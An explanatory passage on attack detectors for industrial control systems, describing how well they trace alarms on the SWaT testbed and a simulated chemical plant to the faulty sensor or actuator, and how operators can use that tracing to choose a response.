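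Koistinen and colleagues' detector achieved the 75% share for the 20 attacks it detected on SWaT. It also graphs which signals seem to influence each other, and the researchers themselves judged this graph at least partly right in 12 of the 20.

An alarm can list the wrong devices because a change in one part of a plant affects readings elsewhere. When an intruder switched on a pump, the alarm listed a flow meter and two valves, because the pump's effect was most visible there. Replacing the flow meter would have been wasted effort, but an operator might have found the pump by asking what could have changed the flow. The version that monitors network messages can identify only a controller or computer, which may have dozens of sensors connected to it.

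In a poster, Fung and colleagues report a wider test of eight methods for tracing an alarm to a sensor or actuator, using more than 200 simulated attacks on a chemical plant. Combining several methods worked better than any single one. Tracing was less accurate for actuators that are only on or off, and early in an attack, when operators have the most time to act.

Even an imperfect indication of which component is at fault helps operators choose a response. If the alarm points to the scheduler's inflow commands and the level sensor agrees with a hand measurement, returning to conventional control should solve the problem. If the alarm points to the level sensor, the backup controller may be reading the same false level, in which case switching to it would leave the tank just as likely to overflow.
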